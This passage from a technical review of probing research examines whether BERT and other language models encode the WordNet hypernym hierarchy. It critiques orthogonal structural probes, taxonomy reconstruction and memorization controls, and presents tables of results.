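The scaling vector thus shows how many directions the probe needs for a target. Limisiewicz and Mareček trained V and the scaling vectors directly. In their joint runs, all eight targets share one rotation, and each has its own scaling vector. Dimension 40, for example, is then the same direction for hypernymy as for syntax, so one can count the dimensions that both use. Decomposing an ordinary probe after training would give the same information about a single target, but two ordinary probes would have different rotations, so their dimensions wouldn't correspond.

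Gradient descent doesn't keep V a rotation of its own accord, so they added a penalty to the training objective:

λ ( ‖VᵀV − I‖² + ‖VVᵀ − I‖² )

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only when V is exactly orthogonal, that is, a rotation or reflection. It soon became small in training. Most of the weights in the scaling vector also collapsed, to between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻³⁰, which left little doubt about which dimensions counted. Limisiewicz and Mareček set the cutoff at 10⁻⁴ and found that lower cutoffs selected much the same dimensions.

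### Scores by target and layer

The table gives the best test score across the 24 layers for each target, with the layer in brackets. Choosing the layer by its test score slightly inflates the scores in every row. For random trees, the scores come from the training sentences, to see how much a probe can memorise.

| Target | Scaling vector only | Ordinary probe | Orthogonal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
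| Hypernym distance | 0.560 (13) | 0.816 (6) | 0.803 (6) |
| Hypernym depth | 0.572 (13) | 0.892 (8) | 0.882 (8) |
| Dependency distance | 0.513 (18) | 0.843 (17) | 0.842 (17) |
| Dependency depth | 0.459 (17) | 0.856 (18) | 0.858 (17) |
| Distance in word order | 0.441 (1) | 0.980 (4) | 0.979 (4) |
| Random-tree distance | 0.149 (17) | 0.242 (19) | 0.220 (18) |

The orthogonal probe can express every distance the ordinary one can, so its slightly lower hypernym scores must come from training. Limisiewicz and Mareček note that its objective is not convex, which means that gradient descent may not find the best solution.

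Scores for hypernym distance peaked at layer 6 and scores for syntax at layers 16 to 18, which fits the usual view that BERT's lower half is more lexical and its upper half more syntactic. It is unclear how sharp the hypernym peak is, because Limisiewicz and Mareček reported higher scores in an earlier version of the paper and described hypernym distance there as steady across all layers.

The first column comes from probes without a rotation, which can only reweight BERT's 1,024 coordinates. The score for hypernym distance fell to 0.560. Limisiewicz and Mareček conclude that the relevant directions don't line up with individual coordinates. This is convincing for syntax, because a word's place in the dependency tree changes from sentence to sentence and the probe cannot simply memorize it. For hypernymy, the drop may have a second cause. A rotation of 1,024 dimensions adds more than half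 a million degrees of freedom, and the probe may use some of them to store the positions of particular words. A probe with only 1,024 adjustable weights has far less room to do this, so 0.560 is the more reliable figure.

### How many dimensions hypernym distance uses

When trained on one target at a time, the orthogonal probe used 263 of the 1,024 dimensions for hypernym distance and 19 for hypernym depth. The smaller number applies only to depth, though later descriptions of this work sometimes say that about twenty dimensions are enough for the WordNet hierarchy. Depth is a much simpler target because it is one number per word, and a single dimension could hold it exactly if each word's coordinate were the square root of its depth. Fitting the distances between all the nodes of a tree exactly takes nearly as many dimensions as there are nodes, and even an approximate fit takes many.

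The probe can work with fewer than 263 dimensions. Limisiewicz and Mareček added a second penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the scaling vector's entries towards zero for dimensions that contribute little. The weakest penalty left 92 dimensions and a score of 0.792, and the strongest left 52 and a score of 0.737. The probe for dependency depth still scored 0.822 with one dimension.

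They also removed dimensions at random. For each target they split the selected dimensions into groups, dropped one group at a time and averaged the scores:

| Target | Dimensions selected | All kept | A quarter dropped | Half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym distance | 263 | 0.805 | 0.768 | 0.722 |
| Hypernym depth | 19 | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.784 |
| Dependency distance | 189 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.741 |
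| Distance in word order | 98 | 0.979 | 0.890 | 0.627 |
| Random-tree distance | 399 | 0.222 | 0.215 | 0.208 |

Predictions of hypernym distance got only slightly worse when dimensions were removed, and Limisiewicz and Mareček infer that BERT spreads this information over many dimensions, none of them essential. An approximate tree built from random directions would behave the same way. In 263 dimensions, its squared distances have a standard deviation of about 9 percent of the path length, and halving the dimensions raises this only to about 12 percent. The small decline is not evidence that the model itself encodes the hierarchy, because a probe that had scattered memorised words over a few hundred dimensions would lose just as little if half of them were removed, and the random trees lost even less.

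### Separation from syntax

In the joint runs, hypernym distance used 131 dimensions at layer 16 and dependency distance used 126, and they had none in common. Hypernym depth shared none with syntax either. Two sets of this size picked at random from 1,024 would share about 16, so the absence of overlap is not an accident of small numbers. The same calculation for the other layers that Limisiewicz and Mareček report gives a clear pattern:

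| Layer | Hypernym distance | Dependency distance | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 551 | 109 | 43 | 59 |
| 6 | 346 | 81 | 2 | 27 |
| 16 | 131 | 126 | 0 | 16 |
| 24 | 173 | 463 | 82 | 78 |

The separation is nearly complete at layers 6 and 16, weak at layer 1 and absent at layer 24, where the overlap is what random choice would produce. Limisiewicz and Mareček limit their claim to the two kinds of tree they tested. Syntactic and lexical information may still be correlated in BERT, and trees from other annotation schemes might overlap.

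Nouns that play similar grammatical roles might also tend to be close in WordNet, so a hypernymy probe could have picked up the roles instead of the meanings. The probe shares no directions with syntax, which rules this out, at least for anything the dependency probe detects. The result does not show whether the probe uses a word's place in the taxonomy or only the word's identity, because directions that identify words could be just as separate from syntax.

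### Whether the probe memorised its words

Although the test sentences were new to the probe, many of their words had appeared in training, since common nouns recur constantly in web text. Positions that the probe memorised for these words could account for much of the 0.816 score. Limisiewicz and Mareček do not report a separate score for test words absent from the training sentences.

They take the low score on random trees as a sign that their probes don't memorise. That would follow if each noun had kept the same random position in every sentence, but not if they drew a new tree for each sentence.

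Neither the paper nor the guide to its code, *The repository contains code for Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, specifies whether the random trees were drawn separately for each sentence or once for the whole vocabulary. The results strongly suggest a new tree for each sentence. At layer 16 the random-tree probe used 50 of the 70 dimensions that encode distance in word order, when about 18 would be expected by chance. Its distances must therefore have been related to word order to some extent, which is natural if each tree was drawn over the words of a sentence but hard to explain if a single tree was drawn over the vocabulary. In the earlier version of the paper, Limisiewicz and Mareček also reported a score of 0.151 for random trees on unseen sentences. The probe could not have memorised those trees, so most of its training score of 0.22 comes from regularities such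 as word order. The control therefore doesn't show whether the hypernym probe stored one position for each common noun and verb.

### Nine languages in multilingual BERT

A few months later, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, extended the experiment to multilingual BERT, a single model trained on many languages. They sampled 4,000 sentences from a treebank in each of nine languages and took the hypernym distances from Open Multilingual Wordnet, which links words in many languages to English WordNet synsets. Hypernymy was clearest at layer 5 and syntax at layer 7.

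They compared three arrangements: a separate probe for each language, a separate rotation for each language with a shared scaling vector, and one probe for all nine languages.

| Language | Distance, own probe | Same, on validation sentences | Distance, one probe for all | Depth, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.756 | 0.898 | 0.718 | 0.853 |
| Spanish | 0.841 | 0.880 | 0.816 | 0.881 |
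| French | 0.794 | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.844 |
| Slovene | 0.639 | 0.867 | 0.597 | 0.779 |
| Finnish | 0.657 | 0.664 | 0.614 | 0.784 |
| Basque | 0.679 | 0.714 | 0.616 | 0.842 |
| Arabic | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.758 | 0.906 |
| Indonesian | 0.719 | 0.857 | 0.668 | 0.852 |
| Chinese | 0.800 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.875 |

The differences between languages are hard to interpret because the hypernym distance scores are unstable. The English score fell from 0.898 on the validation sentences to 0.756 on the test sentences, and the Slovene score fell from 0.867 to 0.639. The English scores for hypernym depth (0.844 and 0.853) and dependency distance (0.816 and 0.812) barely changed. The drop in English hypernym distance is also larger than the difference in that measure between the two versions of the BERT-large paper.

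Sharing one scaling vector across languages while keeping a separate rotation for each changed the average distance score by only 0.004. Limisiewicz and Mareček take this to suggest that the languages' representations have the same shape and differ by a rotation. The test is weak, though, because each language's rotation is free, so the shared vector fixes how many directions the probe uses and how strongly it weights them, but not which directions they are.

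The single probe for all nine languages is more informative. Its average distance score was 0.705, compared with 0.735 for separate probes, and the drop was about the same for Indo-European languages as for the others. Depth scores fell more, most of all in Arabic, where they dropped from 0.906 to 0.601. One matrix would have had to store the common words of nine languages in 768 dimensions to get the distance scores by memorising. That seems hard unless the model already gives translations similar vectors, in which case learning a position for *dog* also helps with *perro*.

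Hypernym distance also remained separate from syntax. In a joint run at layer 7, it used 58 dimensions and dependency distance used 142, with none shared.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained a dependency-tree probe on eight languages and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for five held-out languages. The probes attached between 53 and 71 percent of words to the right parent. Limisiewicz and Mareček did not run this test for hypernymy, where it would have come close to testing the probe on new words, since a Basque noun seldom looks like its Spanish or Finnish counterpart.

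## Rebuilding part of WordNet from nine models

In *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021) gave static and contextual vectors the same test, whereas Limisiewicz and Mareček had no static embeddings to compare with BERT. They trained a classifier to predict from two words' vectors whether one word is an ancestor of the other in WordNet, meaning a hypernym any number of links away. They then used its predictions to rebuild a small part of the tree. The nine models were two static embeddings (word2vec and GloVe), five contextual encoders (ELMo, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) and two text generators (GPT-2 and T5). The contextual encoders did best, but they beat GloVe by about five points at most, and none of the rebuilt trees closely matched WordNet's.

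### Sense-tagged words from dictionary definitions

For every synset, the contextual models needed a sentence containing a word marked with that sense. Aspillaga and colleagues took these sentences from the Princeton WordNet Gloss Corpus, which consists of WordNet's definitions (glosses) with their words linked to synsets. If a definition describes a poodle as a dog with a curly coat, for example, the corpus links *dog* to the synset for the animal, not the one for the frankfurter. According to Princeton WordNet's *Semantically Tagged glosses*, annotators linked about 330,000 words and phrases by hand, and software linked another 119,000. Aspillaga and colleagues used a part of the corpus that covers 34,371 synsets and 230,215 hypernym relations.

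They picked a sentence for each synset, ran the model on it and kept the activations of the word's first token. They concatenated the activations from all layers, which gives 25,600 numbers per word for BERT-large, compared with 300 for the static embeddings.

Using a word's first token puts GPT-2 at a disadvantage when the word is split into several tokens, as *angiosperm* is, because GPT-2, unlike BERT, cannot use the tokens that follow.

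The choice of sentences may favour contextual models. A definition usually names a hypernym of the word it defines, so many of the sentences containing *dog* define kinds of dog. Unlike a static embedding, a contextual activation could reflect this use of the word as a general category, which would help the classifier tell ancestor from descendant.

### Predicting which synset is the ancestor

To build training examples, Aspillaga and colleagues sampled a synset, one of its direct or indirect hypernyms, and an unrelated synset from another part of the taxonomy. Poodle, dog and chair would be one such group. Each group gives six ordered pairs. Here, only poodle followed by dog is a positive example, and the other five pairs, including dog followed by poodle, are negative. To balance the training, they weighted each positive example five times as much as a negative one.

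The classifier shrinks each vector with a trained linear layer, joins the two results and passes them through a neural network with one hidden layer of 384 units. It outputs the estimated probability that one synset is an ancestor of the other. A distance probe could not tell which synset is the ancestor, because the distance from poodle to dog is the same as the distance from dog to poodle.

Aspillaga and colleagues used 70 percent of the synsets for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing, with no synset or word in more than one part, which prevents lexical leakage. They also replaced the vectors with random ones. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which they took to show that the classifier does not memorise words. But a classifier that memorises would also fall to chance on unseen words with random vectors, so the safeguard against memorisation is the separation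 of the words.

Aspillaga and colleagues scored the classifier on F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted pairs that are correct) and recall (the share of correct pairs that it accepts). A classifier can get a high F1 without identifying which word is more general. Suppose it detects that poodle and dog are related but ignores their order. It accepts both orders and rejects the four pairs that combine either word with chair, so its recall is 1. If the test counts every pair once, precision is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67. If the positive pair counts five times, as in training, precision is 5/6 and F1 is 0.91. They describe their setup as balanced, which suggests the second case, and no model reached 0.91. An F1 of about 0.8 could therefore come mostly from detecting related words.

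### From pairwise predictions to a tree

To produce a tree, the method has to identify which ancestor is the direct parent. Accepting every pair with a high probability would make both dog and animal parents of poodle, because both are its ancestors. Aspillaga and colleagues tried two ways of turning h(u, v), the estimated probability that u is an ancestor of v, into a distance between parent and child.

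The simpler one, the Model Confidence Metric, is

d(u, v) = 1 − h(u, v)

The reconstruction assumes that the classifier is more confident about near ancestors than distant ones. Every ancestor gets the training label 1, so training doesn't reward this difference, but F1 did fall as the number of links between two synsets grew.

The other, the Transitive Intersections Metric, uses the rest of the tree:

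d(u, v) = −h(u, v) · Σ over j of [ h(u, j)·h(v, j) + h(j, u)·h(j, v) ]

where j runs over all the other synsets. The first product is large when j is a descendant of both u and v, and the second when j is an ancestor of both. A direct parent shares more of these relatives with its child than a distant ancestor does. Dog adds little to the score for animal and poodle because it lies between them: it is a descendant of one and an ancestor of the other.

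The three-node example below uses invented probabilities to show how the two can differ. The classifier assigns a slightly higher probability to "animal" being an ancestor of "poodle" than to "dog" being one.

| Link from parent to child | h | Confidence metric | Intersections metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal → dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.51 |
| dog → poodle | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.51 |
| animal → poodle | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.13 |
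| dog → animal | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.06 |
| poodle → dog | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.07 |
| poodle → animal | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.02 |

For dog → poodle, for instance, the only other node is animal. The sum is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.73, and multiplying by −0.7 gives −0.51.

The last step finds a minimum spanning arborescence. This is the set of links with the smallest total distance that gives every node except the root exactly one parent and contains no loops. Choosing the nearest parent for each node separately would not be enough, because two nodes could each end up as the other's parent. With animal as the root, there are three possible trees:

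| Tree | Total, confidence metric | Total, intersections metric |
|---|---|---|
| animal → dog, dog → poodle | 0.4 | −1.02 |
| animal → dog, animal → poodle | 0.3 | −0.64 |
| animal → poodle, poodle → dog | 1.1 | −0.20 |

The confidence metric wrongly places poodle directly under animal, while the intersections metric produces the correct chain. The method repeats the search with each of the other nodes as the root and keeps the tree whose links have the highest total h. Under both metrics, the tree rooted at animal has the highest total.

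Chen, Lin and Klein (2020), in *Constructing Taxonomies from Pretrained Language Models*, built trees in a similar way, but to make accurate taxonomies rather than to test what a model encodes. Their system scores each possible parent-child link directly, so it needs no separate measure of closeness, and then finds the tree with the highest total score. They trained it on parts of WordNet and tested it on others, where it reached an F1 of 0.667 on ancestor relations.

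### Static vectors trail by a few points

The table gives the classifier's F1 with all of a model's layers joined together and with its best single layer.

| Model | Numbers per word, all layers | F1, all layers | Best layer | F1, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 300 | 0.768 | | |
| GloVe | 300 | 0.788 | | |
| GPT-2 | 9,984 | 0.786 | 6 | 0.792 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78,400 | 0.795 | 13 | 0.803 |
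| T5-small | 7,168 | 0.816 | 4 | 0.820 |
| T5-large | 51,200 | 0.815 | 17 | 0.833 |
| ELMo-small | 768 | 0.799 | 2 | 0.788 |
| ELMo-large | 3,072 | 0.831 | 2 | 0.833 |
| BERT-base | 9,984 | 0.824 | 10 | 0.819 |
| BERT-large | 25,600 | 0.818 | 14 | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9,984 | 0.839 | 5 | 0.827 |
| RoBERTa-large | 25,600 | 0.822 | 13 | 0.831 |
| XLNet-base | 9,984 | 0.831 | 4 | 0.829 |
| XLNet-large | 25,600 | 0.821 | 6 | 0.824 |
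| ALBERT-base | 9,984 | 0.818 | 12 | 0.807 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 53,248 | 0.823 | 4 | 0.819 |

GloVe trails BERT-large by 3 points and RoBERTa-base by 5, and roughly ties with the smaller GPT-2. The reported margins of error are mostly around 1 point, so the gap to the best encoders is probably real but small. GloVe was trained on 42 billion tokens, compared with 3.9 billion for BERT and 0.8 billion for ELMo, so a shortage of text does not explain the gap.

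The number of dimensions may explain part of the gap, since a longer vector gives the classifier more features and more trainable weights. GloVe is closest in size to the best layer of ELMo-small, which has 256 dimensions, and both score 0.788. But T5-small reaches 0.820 with a single layer of 512 dimensions, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Context seems to help with ambiguous words. The number of senses a word had affected how well the static embeddings did, but made little difference to the contextual and generative models.

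The best layer varied widely between models. Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that BERT and RoBERTa hold this information in their upper layers and XLNet and ALBERT in their lower ones, but the table only loosely supports this. RoBERTa-base did best at layer 5 of 12, and the two versions of ALBERT did best at layers 12 and 4, though both have 12 layers. The best layer often scored almost the same as all layers together, so its exact position may mean little. The result for T5 is clearer, with most of the information in its encoder, the half that reads the input. BERT-large did best at layer 14, well above layer 6, where Limisiewicz and Mareček's distance probe peaked.

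### How close the rebuilt trees came

Rebuilding all of WordNet would have meant scoring billions of pairs of nouns. Aspillaga and colleagues instead chose 46 synsets with easily recognisable relations, none of them used in training or validation. They compared each rebuilt tree with the true one by tree edit distance, which in its usual form is the smallest number of nodes to insert, delete or rename to turn one tree into the other. Averaged over the two metrics, the distances were:

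| Model (large version where there is one) | Tree edit distance |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 59 |
| GloVe | 58 |
| T5 | 56 |
| GPT-2 | 55 |
| RoBERTa | 55 |
| ELMo | 53 |
| ALBERT | 51 |
| XLNet | 50 |
| BERT | 49 |

Neither metric was consistently better. The intersections metric gave the better tree for GloVe (56 against 60), and the confidence metric gave the better one for XLNet (48 against 52).

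The ranking favors the contextual encoders, but even 49 is a large distance for a tree of 46 nodes. A tree of the right shape with every name wrong would need at most 46 changes. A flat tree might also be closer to WordNet than BERT's. In the small organism tree, putting all six other nodes directly under organism gives a distance of 4, because plant and animal each have to be deleted and reinserted above their children. At two changes per parent node, a flat tree of 46 nodes would have a distance of about 40 if 20 of the nodes below the root have children in WordNet. Aspillaga and colleagues give no score for a flat or random tree.

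The paper describes BERT-large's tree as capturing the main categories but missing the finer relations. One reason may be that the unrelated synset in the training pairs always came from another part of the taxonomy, so the classifier had little training in rejecting siblings such as poodle and terrier. Sibling pairs are common in a real tree, and most pairs of nodes are not ancestor and descendant.

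There is only one small tree per model, so a few misplaced nodes could also change the ranking. RoBERTa-large had a slightly higher F1 than BERT-large, but its tree was 6 edits further from WordNet's.

### Specific concepts and taxonomic groups

Most models did worse on more specific synsets and better on those with many hyponyms. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that a general word like *animal* appears in more varied contexts, partly because writers also use it for particular animals. But very frequent words were harder, especially for the static and generative models.

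The averages also hide large differences between subjects:

| Category | GloVe | GPT-2 | T5 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.832 |
| Social group | 0.758 | 0.816 | 0.787 | 0.852 | 0.855 |
| Person | 0.735 | 0.721 | 0.774 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Part | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.750 | 0.744 |
| Taxonomic group | 0.665 | 0.303 | 0.694 | 0.480 | 0.492 |

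BERT's lead over GloVe is large for artifacts and social groups, almost nothing for people, and reversed for parts. Taxonomic groups, such as biological families and genera, were hard for every model, and both static embeddings beat all five contextual encoders on them. After reading some of the sentences, Aspillaga and colleagues suspected that the context was misleading, because one could often replace the group's name with another and still have a sensible definition. Splitting long Latin names into tokens may also have hurt GPT-2, but this is a less likely explanation for BERT because it processes the whole name.

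### A later test with direct links only

The classifier's training data included both direct and indirect hypernyms. Cao, Yamada and colleagues object in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) that this makes it fairly easy to learn that hypernymy is transitive. They also object to joining the two vectors, because the classifier then works in a space of word pairs rather than the model's own space.

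Their own probe scores a pair by multiplying one vector by a trained matrix and taking the dot product with the other. They trained it on direct links between nouns in a sense-tagged corpus, tested it on different words, and subtracted from its F1 the F1 of the same probe on random vectors. For hypernymy, the difference was 0.12 for fastText, a static embedding, 0.23 for ModernBERT and 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B. The contextual models kept their lead in this stricter test, but all the scores were low. On indirect hypernyms, which were not in the training data, Llama's score stayed above 0.10 up to six links and fell below zero at nine, while fastText's average was below zero.

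Cao and colleagues also measured how much the score depended on context. For Llama, hiding the word lowered the hypernymy score by 0.17 on average, while disrupting the context lowered it by 0.06. For ModernBERT, hiding the word lowered the score by 0.11 and disrupting the context lowered it by 0.15. Context is therefore not always the main reason a contextual model outperforms static embeddings.

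### Whether the knowledge is linearly encoded

Aspillaga and colleagues used a nonlinear classifier because they could not recover WordNet's structure with linear probes like Hewitt and Manning's. They concluded that the models do not encode this knowledge linearly. They suggested that models encode syntax linearly because predicting text requires it, whereas knowledge of the taxonomy is a by-product that models may not rely on.

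The failure of their linear probes is weak evidence for this, because they don't report scores for the probes or describe how they trained them. Other linear probes have partly succeeded. Limisiewicz and Mareček's probes ranked distances well within sentences, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) cites later work that recovered WordNet distances from activations with linear maps.

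In one small artificial case, clustering recovered a taxonomy without a trained map. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, on text that included facts about eight invented words. A three-level binary tree, never stated in the text, determined which properties the words shared. Clustering the words by the cosine distance between their activations at layer 8 of 16 recovered the tree exactly, although the same method had failed before this training. There are 315 ways to arrange eight words in such a tree, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. The task was much easier than rebuilding WordNet, because the tree was balanced, the text repeated its facts constantly, and the clustering only had to group the words at the bottom.

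## Hypernym probes tested on words they were not trained on

A probe tested on words it was trained on may have memorised their places in the hierarchy, as Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe may have done with common nouns. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT activations to judge whether one word is a hypernym of another. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time. The probe was right 92.8 percent of the time when only the specific word was new, but 58.5 percent of the time when both words were new.

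### Familiar and unfamiliar categories

Ravichander and colleagues drew their pairs from a set of 576 specific nouns, each with a single sense in WordNet and belonging to one of nine categories: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower or vegetable. They took a Wikipedia sentence for each word and averaged BERT's output vectors over the word's tokens. To make the false pairs hard, they might pair *robin* with *fish* or *insect* but not with *vehicle*, so a probe could not rule them out just by telling animals from objects.

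The probe was a small neural network that took as input the two vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of this probe and of a version given only the hypernym. The static scores are the best from word2vec, GloVe and fastText.

| Input to the probe | Only the specific word new | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| Static vectors, hypernym only | 56.3 | 56.1 |
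| Static vectors, both words | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| BERT, both words | 92.8 | 58.5 |

BERT's 92.8 percent cannot come from learning which words are usually hypernyms, because a probe given only the hypernym did no better than chance. More likely, the probe learned each category separately. After training on *sparrow* with *bird* and *eagle* with *bird*, it could correctly classify *heron* with *bird* because the vector for *heron* resembles those of the other birds. This requires BERT to encode which words are birds, but not to encode a general pattern that links any word to its hypernym. When the hypernym itself was new, the probe had no training examples from its category, and BERT's advantage over static vectors disappeared.

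The probe also had little chance to learn a general pattern in the harder test, because with nine hypernyms and three-fold cross-validation it would have trained on only about six. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence about BERT than the 34-point drop suggests.

### How a probe can learn words instead of the relation

Levy, Remus and colleagues described this problem before BERT existed, in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015), and called it lexical memorization. If the training pairs include dog–animal, cat–animal and owl–animal, all labelled as hypernymy, a classifier can learn that any pair ending in *animal* is probably correct, and it will then accept banana–animal. It can also learn that *poodle* is usually the specific word of a pair and accept poodle–vehicle.

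Levy and colleagues trained classifiers that received only the identity of the second word in each pair. On BLESS, a collection of word pairs partly drawn from WordNet, such a classifier reached an F1 of 0.96, and adding information about the contexts words occur in didn't raise it. When the training and test pairs shared no words, the best score on BLESS was 0.67.

Training and testing on different words does not remove every shortcut. A new word's vector can still indicate that it is a general term, for instance because the word often occurs before "such as". Levy and colleagues tested for this by recombining words from correct test pairs into false ones such as banana–animal. Their classifiers accepted the false pairs about 0.94 times as often as the true ones.

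The cause lies in how the classifiers combined the two vectors. A linear classifier on joined vectors x and y computes

score(x, y) = a·x + b·y + c

where a, b and c are fixed after training. The score is a sum of one part for each word, so

score(dog, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(dog, fruit) + score(banana, animal)

If the classifier accepts pairs with a positive score and accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive, so at least one of the false pairs must also have a positive score. The same holds for the difference between the vectors, because it is also a sum of one part per word.

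Keeping the training and test vocabularies separate means discarding every pair that has one word in each. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), this cut a dataset from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. The paper also notes that knowing how often a word acts as a hypernym can help a working system. This knowledge is a problem only when the aim is to find out what the vectors encode.

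### Nouns from different sentences

Cao and colleagues combined several of these safeguards in 2026. They took their words from SemCor, a set of 352 articles in which annotators marked each content word with its WordNet sense. They kept 68,228 occurrences of single-word nouns, covering 10,409 synsets, and left out names and abbreviations.

They excluded pairs whose words occur in the same sentence, because co-occurrence might reveal the relation. That possibility was their main objection to Limisiewicz and Mareček's design. They also split the vocabulary by lemma, or dictionary form, so that a probe trained on *leg* was not tested on *legs*.

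Cao and colleagues split the lemmas into quarters and set one quarter aside for each test. If the lemmas of a pair fall into the quarters at random, both are in the test quarter with probability 1/16 and both are in the other three with probability 9/16. The remaining 6/16 of the pairs have one lemma in each group and are excluded. SemCor contains 3,571 direct hypernym pairs of senses, so a probe would have been trained on about 2,000 of them and tested on about 220 each time. They repeated the four-way split ten times to make the results more stable.

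Every occurrence of one word can pair with every occurrence of the other, so the 3,571 sense pairs gave 769,979 examples, each a pair of occurrences. Two nouns that each occur 100 times contribute 10,000 examples, while two that each occur once contribute one, so frequent nouns dominate both training and scores.

### A probe that compares the two words

The probe had to choose between seven labels: hypernymy, hyponymy, whole–part, part–whole, synonymy, antonymy and no relation. For each label r it computes

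z_r = xᵀ W_r y

where x and y are the vectors of the two words and W_r is a trained matrix. The label with the highest score wins. The formula is called bilinear because it is linear in each word's vector when the other is held fixed. It multiplies features of one word by features of the other, so it can check whether the two match, which the sum in the previous formula cannot do.

Four words with three invented features show the difference:

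| Word | Animal | Fruit | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| banana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| animal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fruit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Let the matrix for hypernymy be

```
 1   0   1
 0   1   1
-1  -1   0
```

Multiplying the vector for *dog* by this matrix gives (1, 0, 1), the direction in which the hypernyms of *dog* should lie. The dot product of this result with *animal* is 2 and with *fruit* is 1. *Banana* scores 2 with *fruit* and 1 with *animal*. The reversed pair, *animal* then *dog*, scores 0. A threshold between 1 and 2 accepts both true pairs and rejects the mismatched and reversed ones.

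A distance probe contains a similar term. Writing A for BᵀB, its squared distance expands to

‖B(x − y)‖² = xᵀAx + yᵀAy − 2xᵀAy

Here A is symmetric, so swapping the words changes nothing. W_r has no such restriction and can therefore represent direction.

Cao and colleagues used random vectors as a baseline. These vectors contain no information about the test words, so a probe trained on them can only learn how common each label is. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hypernymy F1 was 0.49 before they subtracted the baseline and 0.25 afterwards, so the probe trained on random vectors scored 0.24.

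### Direct links and their direction

The comparison covered one static embedding and three contextual models. FastText, the static embedding, builds a fixed vector for each word from its parts. ModernBERT-large and LLaDA-8B learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, a newer alternative to left-to-right generators such as Llama 3.1 8B. The contextual vectors come from each model's final layer. The scores in the table are F1 or shares of pairs with the random baseline subtracted.

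| Measure | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per vector | 300 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Direct hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Direct hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Both orders correct, hypernymy | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Both orders correct, hyponymy | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Indirect hypernymy | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
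| Indirect hyponymy | −0.16 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

All three contextual models beat fastText on direct hypernymy, and Llama scored about twice as high as fastText. But fastText was best on antonyms. The probes recognised unrelated pairs more easily than pairs with any of the real relations. Cao and colleagues warn that the models differ in size and training data, so the lead over fastText cannot be attributed to context alone.

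In the direction test, the probe got credit for a pair only if it labelled both orders correctly, for example robin–bird as hypernymy and bird–robin as hyponymy. Llama's score before subtracting the baseline was 0.25.

As with Aspillaga and colleagues' classifier, a probe that ignored direction could get similar scores. If it identified every hypernym and hyponym pair but chose the direction at random, its F1 would be 0.50 and it would get both orders right a quarter of the time. Llama's probe scored 0.49 and 0.25. It also confused some related pairs with unrelated ones, so it probably did slightly better than chance on direction. Subtracting the random baseline doesn't show whether the probe detects direction, because random vectors carry no information about whether two words are related.

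### Ancestors two to nine links away

Cao and colleagues trained the probe only on direct links, then tested it on ancestors two to nine links away. They dropped pairs whose paths through WordNet differ in length, which removed 5 percent of the indirect pairs.

Scores fell with distance for every model, and even Llama's was negative at nine links. LLaDA's score became negative before the fifth link. The fastText scores were negative beyond four links for hypernymy and at every distance for hyponymy. Averaged over distances and both relations, the scores were 0.13 for Llama, 0.09 for ModernBERT, −0.04 for LLaDA and −0.11 for fastText.

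A score below zero means the probe did worse than one trained on random vectors. This can happen because every pair in this test is a hypernym or hyponym pair, so predicting "no relation" is always wrong. A probe trained only on parents and children may well predict "no relation" for *robin* and *object*, because the two words have little in common. Random vectors carry no information about how similar the words are, so the probe trained on them often predicts "hypernym" or "hyponym", which are common labels in training.

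The decline is consistent with a geometry that follows path length, in which a probe trained on parents should recognise ancestors less often the further they are from the word. But it isn't good evidence for such a geometry, since distant ancestors are also more abstract and occur in different kinds of text.

The test also leaves out most of what path length measures. *Bird* and *fish* are 2 links apart in the small organism tree, but neither is a hypernym of the other, so their correct label is "no relation". *Bird* and *president* have the same label, so this probe learns to treat the two pairs alike, whereas a distance probe has to separate them. Most noun pairs have no hypernym relation, so a probe could classify every hypernym pair correctly and still rank most WordNet distances badly.

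An earlier experiment on BERT found hardly any decline. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, labelled each test pair by finding the most similar training pair and copying its label. They tested equal numbers of hypernym pairs and unrelated pairs at each distance:

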